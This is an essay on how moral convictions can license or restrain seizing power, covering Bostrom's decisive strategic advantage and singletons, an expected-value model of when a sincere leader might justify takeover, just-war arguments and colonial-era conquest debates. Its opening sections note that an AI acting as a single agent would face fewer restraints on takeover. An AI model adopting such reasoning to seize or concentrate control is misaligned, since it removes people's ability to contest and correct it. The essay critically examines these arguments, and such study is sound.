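# Moral conviction as a motive for seizing control

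## What does it mean for a moral conviction to restrain power or to license taking it?

A moral conviction is an attitude that its holder sees as resting on basic right and wrong. Most people expect such convictions to restrain the powerful, since a ruler with a conscience should not do some things that a ruler without one would. But people have also seized power because of their morals. Conquerors have cited a duty to spread the true faith or to civilise, and revolutionaries have claimed a duty to free people who had not asked for their help. In the late 1940s, some prominent thinkers wanted the United States to use its atomic weapons, or the threat of them, to secure a lasting peace. Some people now worry that whoever leads the development of artificial intelligence (AI) might likewise come to feel obliged to take control to prevent a disaster.

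The hardest test of moral conviction as a restraint is whether it would keep someone from using an advantage large enough to overpower every rival when nothing else would stop them.

### The decisive lead

The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up a version of this question in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about machines far more intelligent than people. Bostrom supposes that one project to build such a machine might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to let it dominate the world. In *Superintelligence 7*, a summary of the chapter for a reading group, Katja Grace (2014) separates the question of whether any project will get such a lead from the question of whether a project that got one would use it to form a singleton.

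A singleton is a world order with a single decision-maker at the top that no rival can challenge. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, counts both a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship as possible kinds. A good singleton could end arms races, which separate states find very hard to stop by themselves, but a bad one would ruin the whole civilisation. When one state among many goes wrong, some of its people can leave, its neighbours can intervene, and more successful societies show what reform might look like. Under a bad singleton, there would be no outside society to flee to, get help from or learn from. A decent person could therefore want a singleton and be terribly wrong to want it.

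Bostrom's historical comparison is the United States between 1945 and 1949, when it alone had atomic weapons and did not use them to rule the world. He gives several reasons why a human organisation might hold back. People seldom stake everything they own on a coin toss that would double it, and a state will not normally stake all its territory on a one-in-ten chance of growing tenfold, even though the average result of either bet is what they started with. Revolutions often fail to deliver what their leaders promised, which makes people wary of an irreversible step that nobody has tried before. Conspirators also have reason to fear one another. Suppose that sixty members of a group of a hundred seize power and shut out the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then shut out twenty-five, and twenty of the thirty-five could shut out fifteen, so each of the original hundred has some reason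 to leave the rules alone. People may also be deterred by the deaths, spending and guilt that a takeover would involve, which for a nuclear war of conquest would have been almost unthinkable. Bostrom wanted to show that a machine would have fewer of these reasons to hold back. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a plain retelling of the chapter, explains that an AI system acting as a single agent has no fellow conspirators to worry about.

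Most of the restraints on Bostrom's list would also hold back an unscrupulous person. The plainly moral one is a constraint on means, which forbids certain kinds of act however desirable their results. Bostrom also mentions that people often act out a role or an identity instead of pursuing a goal to the limit, which could reflect conscience or habit.

The other restraints on seizing power weaken as technology improves. Bostrom imagines a state that could disarm all the others at the press of a button, with nobody hurt and almost nothing damaged. Without casualties and damage to deter it, the state would lose much of what might have looked like moral restraint. He then imagines a leader who persuades the other nations to disarm through an extraordinarily effective propaganda campaign for global unity. If the leader did this to benefit everybody, and replaced arms races with a fair and representative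 world government, Bostrom doubts that any convincing moral objection would remain. One possible objection is that people who yield to a campaign nobody could resist have agreed only in form. Still, his reasoning is easy to follow, because taking over the world starts to look permissible when it is bloodless and well intended.

It is unclear whether a decisive lead is possible at all. In a contribution to Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread before a small group can exploit them. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) add that a lead held by the United States would also have to reduce the harm from retaliation to a bearable level, which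 is technically very demanding.

However, the belief that such a lead is coming can do damage by itself. Patell and Guest worry that a rival government might start a preventive war, a war to stop a danger it expects later. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) opposes any national strategy of racing for a decisive lead but lists it among the plans that some key decision-makers take seriously. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) points out that the leader could use its advantage to stop all other AI programmes by force, which would make its own dominance permanent. The person who ordered this could see it as a rescue even if everyone else saw it as a conquest.

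### Conviction, control, domination and legitimacy

Moral convictions are easiest to tell apart from other attitudes when people support the same policy for different reasons. Novak and Skitka (2025), in *Understanding the functional basis of moral conviction*, use the example of legal marijuana. One person wants it legal because they enjoy it, and probably would not end a friendship over it. Another supports it because so many American states have already legalised it. A third sees it as a question of right and wrong, and the answer seems as plain as 2 + 2 = 4. That person will be surer of the position and less tolerant of people who reject it. The definition depends on how someone holds an attitude, whatever its content, so a conviction can be mistaken or even monstrous and still count as moral in this sense. Novak and Skitka call the known effects both reassuring and potentially terrifying,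 because strong moral convictions are associated with both resistance to malevolent authorities and acceptance of violence for a cause.

Taking control means using force, threats or deception to gain power over others without their consent and outside accepted procedures. A tennis club's treasurer who is elected chair has gained power without taking control. If she instead changes the bank passwords and tells the members that the election is cancelled, she has taken control, even if the club's courts are in better shape a year later.

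Domination is power over people who have no effective way to contest or remove it. For example, a tenant with nowhere else to go may have a landlord who can evict him at a day's notice. Even if the landlord is kind and never evicts anyone, the tenant still has to stay on his good side. Many theorists start from a similar idea, which MacRae, in *Does domination require unequal power?*, describes as the arbitrary or unconstrained power to interfere with someone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on domination (2018) records a disagreement over whether having such power is enough for domination, or whether someone must exercise or abuse it.

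If having power over people is enough to dominate them, as the tenant's case suggests, then anyone with a decisive lead dominates everyone else from the day they gain it, however lawfully they gained it and however scrupulous they are. Moral restraint would then improve how the people under that power are treated without making them free. Political thinkers in the republican tradition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as treating domination as the primary political evil, have reason to press this point. Someone who thinks that only the use of power dominates can reply that a leader who leaves others alone has not wronged them.

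Legitimacy is the standing to rule that comes from consent, law or fair procedure. Being right or strong does not confer it. A football referee who misses a foul still has the standing to decide, but a spectator who saw it clearly does not, and neither does the strongest player on the pitch. Some accounts include illegitimacy in the definition of domination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, for example, calls domination an unjust or morally illegitimate form of power. Separating legitimacy from domination is useful for describing a president who wins a fair election and then faces no working court, press or opposition. The president holds office lawfully, but citizens have no effective way to contest what the president does.

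AI companies already rely on the idea of legitimacy in the rules they write. Anthropic has published a "constitution" that sets out how its AI model, Claude, should behave. The law review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes its instruction that Claude should refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. This instruction limits the means of gaining power, but it is only as clear as its idea of legitimacy. Critics in the legal publication Lawfare think that Anthropic overstates the legitimacy of the constitution itself, because being open about a document does not give it institutional standing.

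### Ends, fanaticism and pretexts

Some moral convictions are about ends, such as the belief that nobody should starve or that a war should stop. Others are about what a person may not do to achieve an end. A conviction about an end can license taking control by making an otherwise forbidden act seem permitted or even required, since there is now a moral reason for any act that would achieve the end. A conviction about means rules out some of those acts before anyone weighs their results.

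The same value can restrain power or license taking it. A leader who values freedom may believe "I must not override anyone's freedom," which is a constraint, or "I must bring about a free world," which is a goal that may call for overriding the freedom of whoever stands in the way. Knowing that a leader cares deeply about freedom is therefore little help in predicting what the leader will do.

Strength of conviction is also different from fanaticism, which combines absolute certainty with hatred of an out-group and a willingness to use any means. The essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* treats these traits as matters of degree and notes that a person can have some without the others. It describes a hypothetical "Bayesian Nazi", who lacks absolute certainty and so could still change his mind. Its example of strong conviction without fanaticism is Martin Luther King Jr., whose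 views were radical for their time but who stayed open to evidence, sought allies across racial lines and explicitly opposed violence. King's opposition to violence limited the means he would use, so holding his views more firmly would have given him no reason to take up arms.

By one count, in the essay, fanatical actors account for most deaths from mass violence since 1800. The essay also says that without hatred there is no motive for mass harm. But leaders without fanaticism are not necessarily safe, because taking control does not require a wish to harm anyone. A person who wishes everybody well, has occasional doubts and would use only bloodless methods can still conclude that he ought to be in charge.

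The conviction may also be a pretext. According to the same essay, fanatical movements contain true believers, people who give in to group pressure, cynical opportunists and many who fall somewhere in between. Even a cynic who talks of duty depends on other people's sincere beliefs, because a pretext works only if its audience takes the moral reason seriously.

Leaders can fake scruples as well as duties, and Patell and Guest explain why rivals would struggle to tell. A state on its way to a decisive lead wants to avoid an attack in the meantime. An aggressive state wants this even more than a restrained one because it expects to gain from conquest later. It will therefore match whatever the restrained state would spend on looking harmless, so such spending proves nothing. Patell and Guest add that even if leaders are sincere today, officials can be replaced and their aims can change, so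 a rival may fear that American preferences will turn aggressive as dominance comes within reach. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) is more pessimistic, finding it plausible that no human is trustworthy enough for the power that would come with controlling artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

### Two sincere leaders

Suppose two presidents, Marta and Henrik, live in separate worlds, and each has a decisive lead. Each can shut down every foreign weapons laboratory overnight without killing anyone. Each is certain that otherwise one of those laboratories will release a plague within ten years and kill millions. Both are sincere, and neither hates anybody.

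Henrik's deepest conviction is about an end. He believes that whoever can prevent millions of deaths must do so, so he sees the shutdown as a duty. Foreign governments can rebuild after that one night, so he stations inspectors in every country and keeps the power to strike again. He soon governs people who never chose him and cannot remove him.

Marta also wants to prevent the plague, but her deepest conviction is that nobody may rule people who have not agreed to it, whatever good it would do. She publishes her evidence, opens her own laboratories to inspection and offers the other governments a treaty. She leaves their laboratories running while they decide.

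If both convictions grow stronger, Marta becomes harder to tempt into taking control and Henrik becomes harder to stop from taking it. If both weaken, she may give in and he may hesitate. They are equally sincere and equally certain throughout, so neither sincerity nor certainty can explain why he takes control and she does not.

Marta could still be wrong. If the treaty fails and the plague comes, millions of people she could have saved will die, and Henrik can fairly ask what good her restraint did them. Marta can answer that those people had a claim to decide how to meet the danger, and that Henrik took the decision from them. Her restraint also protects the other governments only for as long as she, or whoever succeeds her, keeps to the rule, because they have no more means of stopping her than they would have of stopping Henrik.

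## How does a moral duty become an argument for taking control?

Henrik, the president who shuts down every foreign weapons laboratory to prevent a plague, needs several beliefs to get from "I must save these people" to "I may rule them." Written out, his reasoning looks like this:

- If nobody takes control, there will be a catastrophe. (Other leaders start from a very great good that they hope to secure.)
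- Only someone in control can prevent it.
- I am able to take control.
- I would use it well.
- The stakes outweigh the wrong of taking control.
- So I may take control.

A further belief turns "may" into "must": anyone who could prevent an evil and does not shares the guilt for it.

A kind person could believe every line of the argument, and several lines concern facts rather than morals: whether the plague will come, whether a treaty could prevent it and whether the shutdown would work. Marta, the president who refuses to rule anyone without their agreement, could agree with Henrik on all three, but she would still deny that the stakes outweigh the wrong.

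### How sure Henrik has to be

Henrik was certain that the plague would come. Suppose instead that he is unsure whether it would come and whether he would rule well. Let q be the chance of a plague if he doesn't take control, and t the chance that he would rule well if he did. A good outcome is worth 1, a plague 0, and bad rule some amount b in between. Assume for now that the shutdown is sure to work.

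If Henrik refrains, the average value of what follows is 1 − q. If he takes control, it is t + (1 − t)b, since he rules well with probability t and badly otherwise. Taking control looks better when

t > 1 − q/(1 − b)

Suppose bad rule is worth 0.2, dreadful but still better than the plague. If the chance of a plague is one in five (q = 0.2), Henrik has to be more than 75% sure that he would rule well. If it is one in two (q = 0.5), the threshold falls to 37.5%, so he could think he would probably rule badly and still conclude that he should take over.

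Takeovers can also fail. Suppose the shutdown has a 30% chance of missing a laboratory or starting a war, and either outcome is worth only 0.1. At q = 0.5, Henrik now has to be about 59% sure of himself. At q = 0.2, no degree of self-trust is enough, because even a perfect ruler could expect only 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.73 from the attempt, while refraining is worth 0.8.

| Chance of a plague if Henrik refrains | Self-trust needed if the shutdown is sure to work | Self-trust needed if it fails 30% of the time |
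|---|---|---|
| 20% | 75% | no amount is enough |
| 30% | 62.5% | about 95% |
| 50% | 37.5% | about 59% |
| 80% | none | about 5% |

The more likely Henrik thinks a plague is, the less sure he has to be that he would rule well to justify taking control. If the shutdown is sure to work and he is 90% sure of ruling well, he needs only a little more than an 8% chance of a plague. If he has no doubts about himself, any chance is enough. Once the chance passes 80%, he could justify taking control even if he knew he would rule badly.

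Doubling the value of every outcome leaves the threshold unchanged, so the size of the catastrophe matters mainly in comparison with the wrong of taking control. The calculation has ignored that wrong so far, since it treats life under a good ruler as equal to life in a free world. If the wrong subtracts 0.1 from the value of taking control, the self-trust that Henrik needs at q = 0.5 rises from 37.5% to 50%. But if the plague would do a thousand times as much harm and the wrong stayed the same size, the wrong would subtract only 0.0001 on the same scale, and the self-trust he needs would stay close to 37.5%.

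If the catastrophe is large enough, then, the wrong of taking control barely affects the decision, which depends mostly on how much Henrik fears the plague and how much he trusts himself. Both are his own estimates, and he may never learn that they are wrong, because if he takes control and no plague comes, he will believe that he prevented it even if it was never coming. We need evidence to tell whether leaders should trust their own judgement that much, and the question matters just as much if the feared catastrophe is caused by AI.

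### Ends that seem worth any sacrifice

The historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin argued in his 1988 lecture "The Pursuit of the Ideal" that if people believed in a final answer to all of humanity's problems, one that would make everyone just and happy for ever, they would think any sacrifice was justified to reach it. A leader who thought that he alone knew the way would also see no reason to let ignorant people choose a different one. Berlin attributed this faith to Lenin, Trotsky and Mao.

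Berlin objected that good things conflict. Complete liberty for the strong leaves the weak unprotected, and strict justice can leave no room for mercy. The idea of a society that realises every value in full therefore makes no sense. Yet people have given their lives for such a society, and it is still promised to a later generation.

In *Utopia and Violence*, a 1947 address in Brussels, the philosopher Karl Popper argued that even a well-meaning planner would turn to force. Science cannot determine which ideal society is best, so people with different ideals cannot always resolve their differences by argument. Reaching any ideal also takes a long time, and earlier steps may be wasted if the aim changes. The planner therefore has to win over or crush his rivals, and then suppress criticism so that people do not change their minds halfway.

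Popper advised fighting concrete evils, such as poverty and disease, and leaving happiness to private life. He added that no generation should be sacrificed for later ones.

Henrik could accept all of this, because arguments against utopias do not obviously apply to someone who only wants to prevent a disaster. He has no blueprint for a perfect society, and a plague is a concrete evil. Berlin also thought that the first public duty was to avoid extreme suffering, and he allowed that desperate situations might call for extreme measures.

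However, Popper preferred concrete evils because people are already suffering from them and can describe them to others, which makes it fairly easy to agree on what to do. Nobody has yet suffered from Henrik's plague. Other governments know of it only through his forecast, and he acts before they can question it. Popper wanted reformers to pick an urgent evil and "try patiently to convince people that we can get rid of it".

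Patience can also be dangerous if the evil could kill people while they are still discussing it. Popper feared that the new weapons might destroy civilisation within ten years, but he still put his hopes in an international court and police force, which would restrain aggressors without any one leader taking charge of the world.

### Alternatives to control

Henrik's calculation compares taking control with doing nothing, so it leaves out Marta's treaty. If a treaty would cut the chance of a plague from 50% to 25%, Henrik would have to be about 69% sure of himself, up from 37.5%, to justify taking control. If his shutdown also had a 30% chance of failing, even complete trust in himself would not be enough, although the treaty would still leave a 25% chance of a plague.

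Michael Walzer made a similar comparison for Iraq in the 2006 preface to *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), his book on the ethics of war. Between 1991 and 2003, an arms embargo, weapons inspections and no-fly zones had contained Saddam Hussein's government. Walzer thought these measures had prevented both weapons development and mass murder, and that the 2003 invasion was therefore unnecessary.

Walzer also considered what he saw as the most plausible argument for invading, which was that containment was expensive and risky and could not go on for ever, so a short war might have been better on balance. He replied that this held only if one was optimistic about the harm the war would do. He thought it was morally wrong for leaders to be that optimistic when other people would bear the risk.

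If Walzer is right, Henrik must lean towards pessimism about his own plan when he applies the formula, rather than use his best guesses, because foreigners who had no say in the plan will suffer if it goes wrong. Henrik could answer that they will also suffer if he is too pessimistic and the plague comes. But if he wrongly refrains, other governments are still free to act on the danger themselves, at least until the plague arrives. They lose that freedom if he wrongly takes control.

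### Using control well

Even if Henrik knows his own character, he may not know how he would rule. In *Politics as Vocation*, a lecture given during the German revolution, the sociologist Max Weber (1919) explained that anyone who wants to establish justice by force needs followers, who want rewards such as booty, power, or the satisfaction of hating their opponents and feeling righteous about it. What the leader achieves therefore depends much more on their motives, which Weber thought were mostly base, than on his own.

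Technology could reduce this problem. In Bostrom's example, a state that could disarm all the others at the press of a button would need few followers to take control. Henrik's difficulties would start afterwards, when his inspectors had power over people who could complain only to him.

Weber had also noticed that some people who had just been preaching love against violence were now calling for one last violent deed to bring about a world without violence. German officers had promised their soldiers before every offensive that this one would bring victory and peace. Henrik makes a similar promise about his single night of force, but he has a reason to stay in control for as long as anyone knows how to make a plague.

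Force does not always lead to permanent rule. Walzer gives the example of Japan, where the American occupiers imposed a constitution that made men and women legally equal. Sixty years later, some on the Japanese right wanted to repeal the equality article. Walzer thought the possibility of repeal helped to justify what the Americans did, because they had left the Japanese able to argue about the rule and change it. An outsider who uses force and then gives people the means to undo the result does not go on dominating them. Henrik cannot easily do this, because his greatest fear is that people will undo what he did.

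### Being right and being in charge

Suppose Henrik is right that the plague is coming, that nothing else will stop it, and that he would govern well. The philosopher David Estlund would still deny that this entitles him to rule. In *Democratic Authority* (2007), Estlund calls the step from knowing best to having the right to rule the "expert/boss fallacy", and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor knows far more than her patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

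Most people have never consented to their government, so Estlund looks for some other basis for political power. He proposes that a justification for power must be acceptable to every point of view except those that are disqualified, for example because they are crazy or vicious. If one religion were true, and knowing best were enough to justify power, its believers would be entitled to rule everyone who mistakenly doubted it. Estlund thinks some of those doubters hold views that deserve to count even though they are wrong, and that their doubts are enough to block the believers' claim to rule.

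He models rightful power on a jury trial. A jailer who is sure that the jury convicted an innocent man may not simply open the cell, even if he is right. Within limits, the verdict binds people because it came from a fair procedure that tends to find the truth. On this view, Henrik is like the jailer because, even if he is right about the plague, he has replaced everyone else's way of deciding with his own.

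In an exchange with Estlund, the economist Bryan Caplan found "because I know best" a much better answer than "because there are more of us" (*The Circularity of General Acceptability?*, Cato Unbound, 2006). He also suspected that Estlund's test of acceptability was close to a circular defence of democracy. Estlund had already granted that majorities boss people too and that some bosses are legitimate (*On Bosses*, Cato Unbound, 2006).

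In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund points out that a coin toss would be as fair as a vote, but nobody would accept laws made that way. He thinks democracy has authority partly because it does better than chance, and because people can accept it without first agreeing on which citizens are wiser. Fabienne Peter, in *Political Authority and Expertise*, gives another reason to resist rule by those who know best, which is that political decisions often concern complex issues on which nobody has sufficiently robust expertise. A forecast of a plague ten years away could well be such an issue.

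Henrik has a better reply than Caplan's. He could say that, like someone who pushes a stranger out of the path of a lorry, he is only using force in an emergency and claims no authority. This argument might apply to the night of the shutdown, but it cannot apply to the years of inspections, when he gives foreign governments orders and threatens to strike them if they disobey.

He could also borrow an argument from Estlund. Suppose I have helped you a lot lately and now need your help cleaning out my garage, so it would be wrong of you to refuse to work under my direction. Estlund thinks you cannot escape my authority by wrongly refusing it, so you still have a duty to follow my instructions. Henrik could say that it would be just as wrong for other governments to refuse his leadership against the plague, so he has authority over them whether they accept it or not.

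Estlund's version of the argument doesn't establish as much as Henrik needs. You would have a duty to help with the garage, but I would have no right to force you. If you wrongly refused to lend me your car, I would still have no right to take it. Closing another country's laboratories by force is much more like taking the car.

### When the stakes are high enough

Walzer is strict about preventive war, but he also gives Henrik some of his best support. Walzer calls a danger a supreme emergency if it is both imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind. In such an emergency, a country fighting a just war may do what the rules of war otherwise forbid. *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"* (William Lund, 2011) summarises the idea as allowing even indiscriminate attacks on enemy civilians if they are genuinely necessary to avoid an imminent and morally disastrous defeat.

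Walzer's main example is Britain's decision to bomb German cities when a Nazi victory seemed close, a decision he defended with some hesitation. Henrik can ask why, if Britain was allowed to kill civilians, he isn't allowed to close laboratories when doing so would hurt no one.

One answer is that his plague may be ten years away, so it is not imminent. Walzer insists on imminence for good reason. He writes in the preface that states should respond with war to the evil that others are doing, but respond differently to the evil they are merely capable of. Henrik might object that it will be too late to act once the plague is imminent. The objection is serious because a requirement to wait makes little sense if waiting removes every chance of success. But the objection also makes his case depend even more on his own forecast, since no one else can see the danger yet.

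Emergencies also end. Walzer thought that the danger of a Nazi victory had passed well before the war was over, and that Britain did most of its bombing of German cities after it had lost this excuse. A leader who has broken a rule in an emergency may find it easy to keep breaking it. The exception also covered only acts of war, so it would not give anyone a right to govern the people they had defeated.

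Jeremy Waldron, in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, asks whether a society's enemies could also appeal to the exception. The governments Henrik plans to shut down could argue that permanent subjection to a foreign ruler is itself a supreme emergency, and they might be right. If so, Henrik's reasoning would entitle them to use forbidden weapons against him, perhaps including the plague he wanted to prevent.

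Some just war theorists reject any such exception. Primoratz (2010), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, describes a split between those who think nothing can override the protection of civilians and those who would override it only in the most extreme circumstances. Brian Orend, as Alex Bellamy reports in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, thinks every available option in a real supreme emergency involves a severe moral violation. If Orend is right, Henrik does wrong whichever option he chooses, and the emergency would not make his takeover innocent.

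Moral philosophers have a more general version of Walzer's idea, called a threshold constraint. Piers Rawling's *Deontology* defines it as a constraint that forbids certain kinds of act, but only up to a certain threshold. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics*, such a constraint might forbid torturing an innocent person to save two lives but allow it to save a thousand. The main alternative is absolutism, which keeps the ban in place even if the world perishes. To many people, this seems like a reason to give up absolutism.

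In one version of the view, the threshold also depends on how bad the act is, so a bloodless takeover would need less justification than a bloody one.

A threshold of a thousand lives is hard to justify over one of nine hundred or two thousand. Any number also has strange effects in cases just below it. If the danger is one life short of the threshold, it may seem permissible to put one more person at risk, because torture would then be allowed and would save everybody. A leader close to the threshold for taking control is similarly tempted to let the danger grow, or just to raise his estimate of it.

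Uncertainty makes this worse. A 1% chance of a billion deaths amounts to ten million expected deaths. If expected deaths count, believing there is a small chance of a huge catastrophe will be enough to cross almost any threshold. The constraint would then fail when a leader with a decisive lead is most likely to be tempted to take control. Requiring the catastrophe to be probable as well as huge could avoid this, as could letting someone other than the leader judge whether it crosses the threshold. Either change would mean missing some chances to prevent a real disaster.

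### From "may" to "must"

So far Henrik has argued only that he may take control, which leaves him free to decide against it. Once he believes that he would share the guilt for a plague he failed to prevent, he no longer has that freedom. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes critics with a similar view, who think that failing to prevent a death one could easily have prevented is as blameworthy as causing it.

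Weber described a similar demand on politicians. He contrasted an ethic of ultimate ends, often called an ethic of conviction, with an ethic of responsibility. Someone who follows the ethic of conviction does what is right and leaves the results to God, while someone who follows the ethic of responsibility must answer for the results he could have foreseen. Under the ethic of responsibility, a politician must resist evil by force, or else he is responsible for its victory.

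In Henrik's case, the ethic of responsibility seems more dangerous than the ethic of conviction, because it gives him his strongest reason to act. A pure ethic of conviction would forbid him to use wrongful means at all, although Weber observed that its followers seldom keep to this in practice. The ethic of responsibility also requires him to answer for the foreseeable results of taking over, including what his inspectors do and how his successors use the power he leaves them. Weber denied that any ethics could establish when a good end justifies dangerous means. He admired the mature person who feels responsible for the consequences and finally says, as both Marta and Henrik could, "Here I stand; I can do no other."

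A real duty to prevent harm may not include a duty to use every means. Suppose a woman who cannot swim sees a child drowning in a river. She should surely break the lock on a boathouse to get a rope. Holding a gun to a stranger's head until he jumps in would be much harder to defend, although it might save the child sooner.

The encyclopedia explains how a duty to help could lead to coercion. If people have an enforceable duty to aid others, and one person could aid them best by forcing two other people to do their share, then that person would have a duty to force them. Some libertarians take this as a reason to deny that anyone has a right to be helped. A less drastic answer is that we owe one another help but may not conscript one another to provide it, at least without a procedure that the people involved could accept. This is why a country may tax its citizens to pay for a hospital but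 a surgeon may not rob them for the same purpose.

The belief about shared guilt that obliges Henrik to take control would also oblige him to keep it after he has prevented the plague. He would still have the power to prevent wars, famines and massacres. If he is guilty of every evil he could have stopped, he would be guilty of the first one that happened after he gave up his power.

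## Which conquests were defended as moral duties?

Henrik is fictional, but people have made arguments like his in public, sometimes while a fleet waited for the outcome. Spanish jurists argued that saving souls justified the conquest of the Americas. French politicians claimed a duty to free Europe and, a century later, to civilise Africa. The Bolsheviks closed an elected assembly and claimed to act for the people who had elected it. Whether or not these men believed their own reasons, the best counterarguments often came from people who shared their creed.

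### Spain in the Americas

In December 1511 a Dominican friar, Antonio de Montesinos, told the Spanish settlers of Hispaniola that they were living in mortal sin because of how they treated the islanders, and asked whether the islanders were not men. The settlers complained to King Ferdinand, who asked theologians and lawyers to consider the question. The friar's protest thus helped to produce the Requerimiento, or "requirement", a text authorising conquest that the jurist Juan López de Palacios Rubios wrote in 1513. Commanders were to read it aloud to indigenous people before making war on them.

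In *Requerimiento* (2026), the English version on the teaching site Empire and American Religion, Palacios Rubios begins by saying that Spaniards and Americans descend from the same man and woman. He then argues that God put St Peter in charge of the whole human race, that the popes inherited his authority, and that one of them gave the islands and the mainland to the Spanish monarchs, so the listeners are already Spanish subjects. They may take the time they need to consider this and may inspect the papal documents. If they acknowledge the Church and the monarchs as their superiors and let priests preach, they will keep their land and families, and nobody will make them convert. If they refuse, or delay "maliciously", the Spaniards will make war on them and sell them as slaves, and he says the deaths will be the listeners' own fault. A notary records the reading.

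Under this argument, villagers who defended themselves were rebels, so Spaniards who might have hesitated to attack a peaceful neighbour could think of themselves as enforcing the law against disobedient vassals. The argument depended on the pope's gift, but the listeners had never heard of the pope. Commanders read the text in Castilian, often without an interpreter, according to Schlager Group's *Requerimiento*. The chronicler Gonzalo Fernández de Oviedo, who carried a copy on an expedition in 1514, recalled entering a village that its people had already abandoned. He later asked the jurist Palacios Rubios whether the reading satisfied a Christian conscience, and Palacios Rubios answered that it did, provided the commander followed the instructions.

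*What Did El Requerimiento Say?*, from the Early Caribbean Digital Archive, likens the text to a ceremonial object that justified Spanish brutality. The ceremony also had a Spanish audience, since the notary and witnesses could tell the Crown that the commander had given fair warning, and the commander could tell his confessor the same.

Over the next three decades Spanish expeditions and their indigenous allies overthrew the Aztec and Inca states, and the Crown assigned the labour of whole communities to settlers. Epidemics killed enormous numbers of people, many of them weakened by war and forced labour.

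Francisco de Vitoria, a Dominican who held the leading chair of theology at Salamanca, argued in a 1539 lecture that the pope's gift was invalid. He said the pope was not the civil ruler of the world and could not have given it away even if he had been. In Vitoria's view, the peoples of the Americas had owned their land and governed themselves before the Spaniards came, and being unbelievers did not change that. If they refused to recognise the pope, or were not persuaded by simply being told about Christianity, that did not justify war against them. He also argued that discovering them gave Spain no better claim to their land than they would have had to Spain if they had discovered it first.

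Vitoria then listed some grounds that could justify war. Spaniards might use force if the Americans violently prevented them from travelling, trading or preaching, or persecuted converts. They might also rescue innocent people from tyranny or human sacrifice, even if those people accepted the practice and did not want to be rescued. He insisted that any force serve the Americans' good and go no further than necessary. But he had replaced a papal grant, which only a Catholic could take seriously, with a duty to help one's neighbour that Henrik could quote word for word. Vitoria also thought that Spain could not simply leave once it had made many converts. The emperor Charles V still disliked the discussion, and wrote that November to the head of Vitoria's convent to stop the friars from debating the Crown's title.

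In 1550 Charles ordered a halt to new conquests while a panel of theologians and jurists at Valladolid heard arguments for and against them. The humanist Juan Ginés de Sepúlveda argued that war was justified because the Americans were barbarians whom wiser people ought to rule, because their idolatry and human sacrifices broke natural law, because the victims of sacrifice needed saving, and because conquest would clear the way for preachers. Bartolomé de las Casas, a Dominican bishop who had once held indigenous labourers, read out his reply over five days.

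Human sacrifice was the hardest point for Las Casas to answer. He argued that the Church had no authority to punish people who had never joined it, and that those who offered human lives were sincerely mistaken about how to honour God. He also argued that a war would kill far more innocent people than the priests ever had. In this last argument, he accepted the duty to rescue the victims but denied that an invasion would fulfil it.

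Sepúlveda and Las Casas both believed that everyone descended from Adam and that every soul was worth saving. Sepúlveda thought it was cruel to delay while those souls were in danger. Las Casas objected that an army could not convert people, because faith accepted under threat was not real faith. Even so, he did not ask Spain to withdraw. He took the pope's grant as an assignment to convert people peacefully, and in his later writings he argued that the monarchs could rightfully rule the Indigenous Americans only with their free consent.

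No one has found a joint verdict from the judges, and the conquests resumed. In 1573 Philip II told his officials to write "pacification" instead of "conquest".

### Europe in Africa

Later colonisers with a moral mission had to explain how they differed from the Spaniards. Jules Ferry tried on 28 July 1885, during a French Chamber of Deputies debate on funding an expedition to Madagascar. He had lost office as prime minister four months earlier over a war in northern Vietnam. In the extracts published as *Les fondements de la politique coloniale*, Ferry conceded that the Spaniards who brought slavery to Central America had failed in their duty as men of a superior race. He maintained that modern Europeans fulfilled it generously and honestly.

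Ferry had three arguments for colonies: French industry needed markets, Europeans had a duty to civilise, and a great power that stayed at home would decline. Camille Pelletan, a radical republican, had mocked the second. He asked what sort of civilisation arrived by cannon fire, whether these peoples were not masters in their own homes, and whether they had invited the French. In the English text of the speech, *Defending Conquest*, Ferry replied that superior races have a right over inferior ones "because they have a duty" to civilise them.

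Ferry's argument is partly sound, because a duty to do something implies permission to do it. But permission to teach people does not include a right to rule them if they refuse to be taught. People can usually release others from a duty owed to them. If a friend has promised you a lift, for example, you can say that you would rather walk. Pelletan was asking whether anyone had given Africans the chance to refuse in this way. Ferry needed to claim racial superiority because people would lose the power to refuse only if they were unfit to judge their own good.

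Other deputies objected at once. Jules Maigne could not believe that Ferry dared to say this in the country that had proclaimed the rights of man. Ferry retorted that if those rights covered the people of equatorial Africa, his critics had no right to impose trade on them either. Raoul Duval said he did not want to impose anything, and Maigne added that proposing was different from imposing. When Ferry claimed that conquest had brought more justice to India, Georges Clemenceau called this very doubtful, and Georges Périn reminded him of Edmund Burke, who had denounced British misrule there a century before.

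Ferry also answered people who preferred gentle methods. He praised the explorer Pierre Savorgnan de Brazza, who had extended French influence in central Africa without force, as an apostle. But in a passage reprinted in Histoire coloniale et postcoloniale's *Quand Jules Ferry et Clemenceau s'opposaient sur la question coloniale* (2003), he said the local people might one day attack the settlements Brazza had founded. He argued that the French would then have to fight back and, for their own safety, impose a protectorate on these tribes, which he called "rebel" even though they had never accepted French rule.

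Clemenceau gave his full reply two days later. He said he had been wary of calling any people inferior since hearing German scholars claim to prove that France was bound to lose the war of 1870 because the French were an inferior race. The example tested Ferry's principle well, because no deputy would have accepted that the Germans had a duty to civilise France. Clemenceau was as proud of French civilisation as Ferry was, but he thought its whole achievement was to remove violence from human relations. He argued that speaking of civilisation while conquering people added hypocrisy to violence. The Chamber approved the money by 291 votes to 142, The Spectator reported that week.

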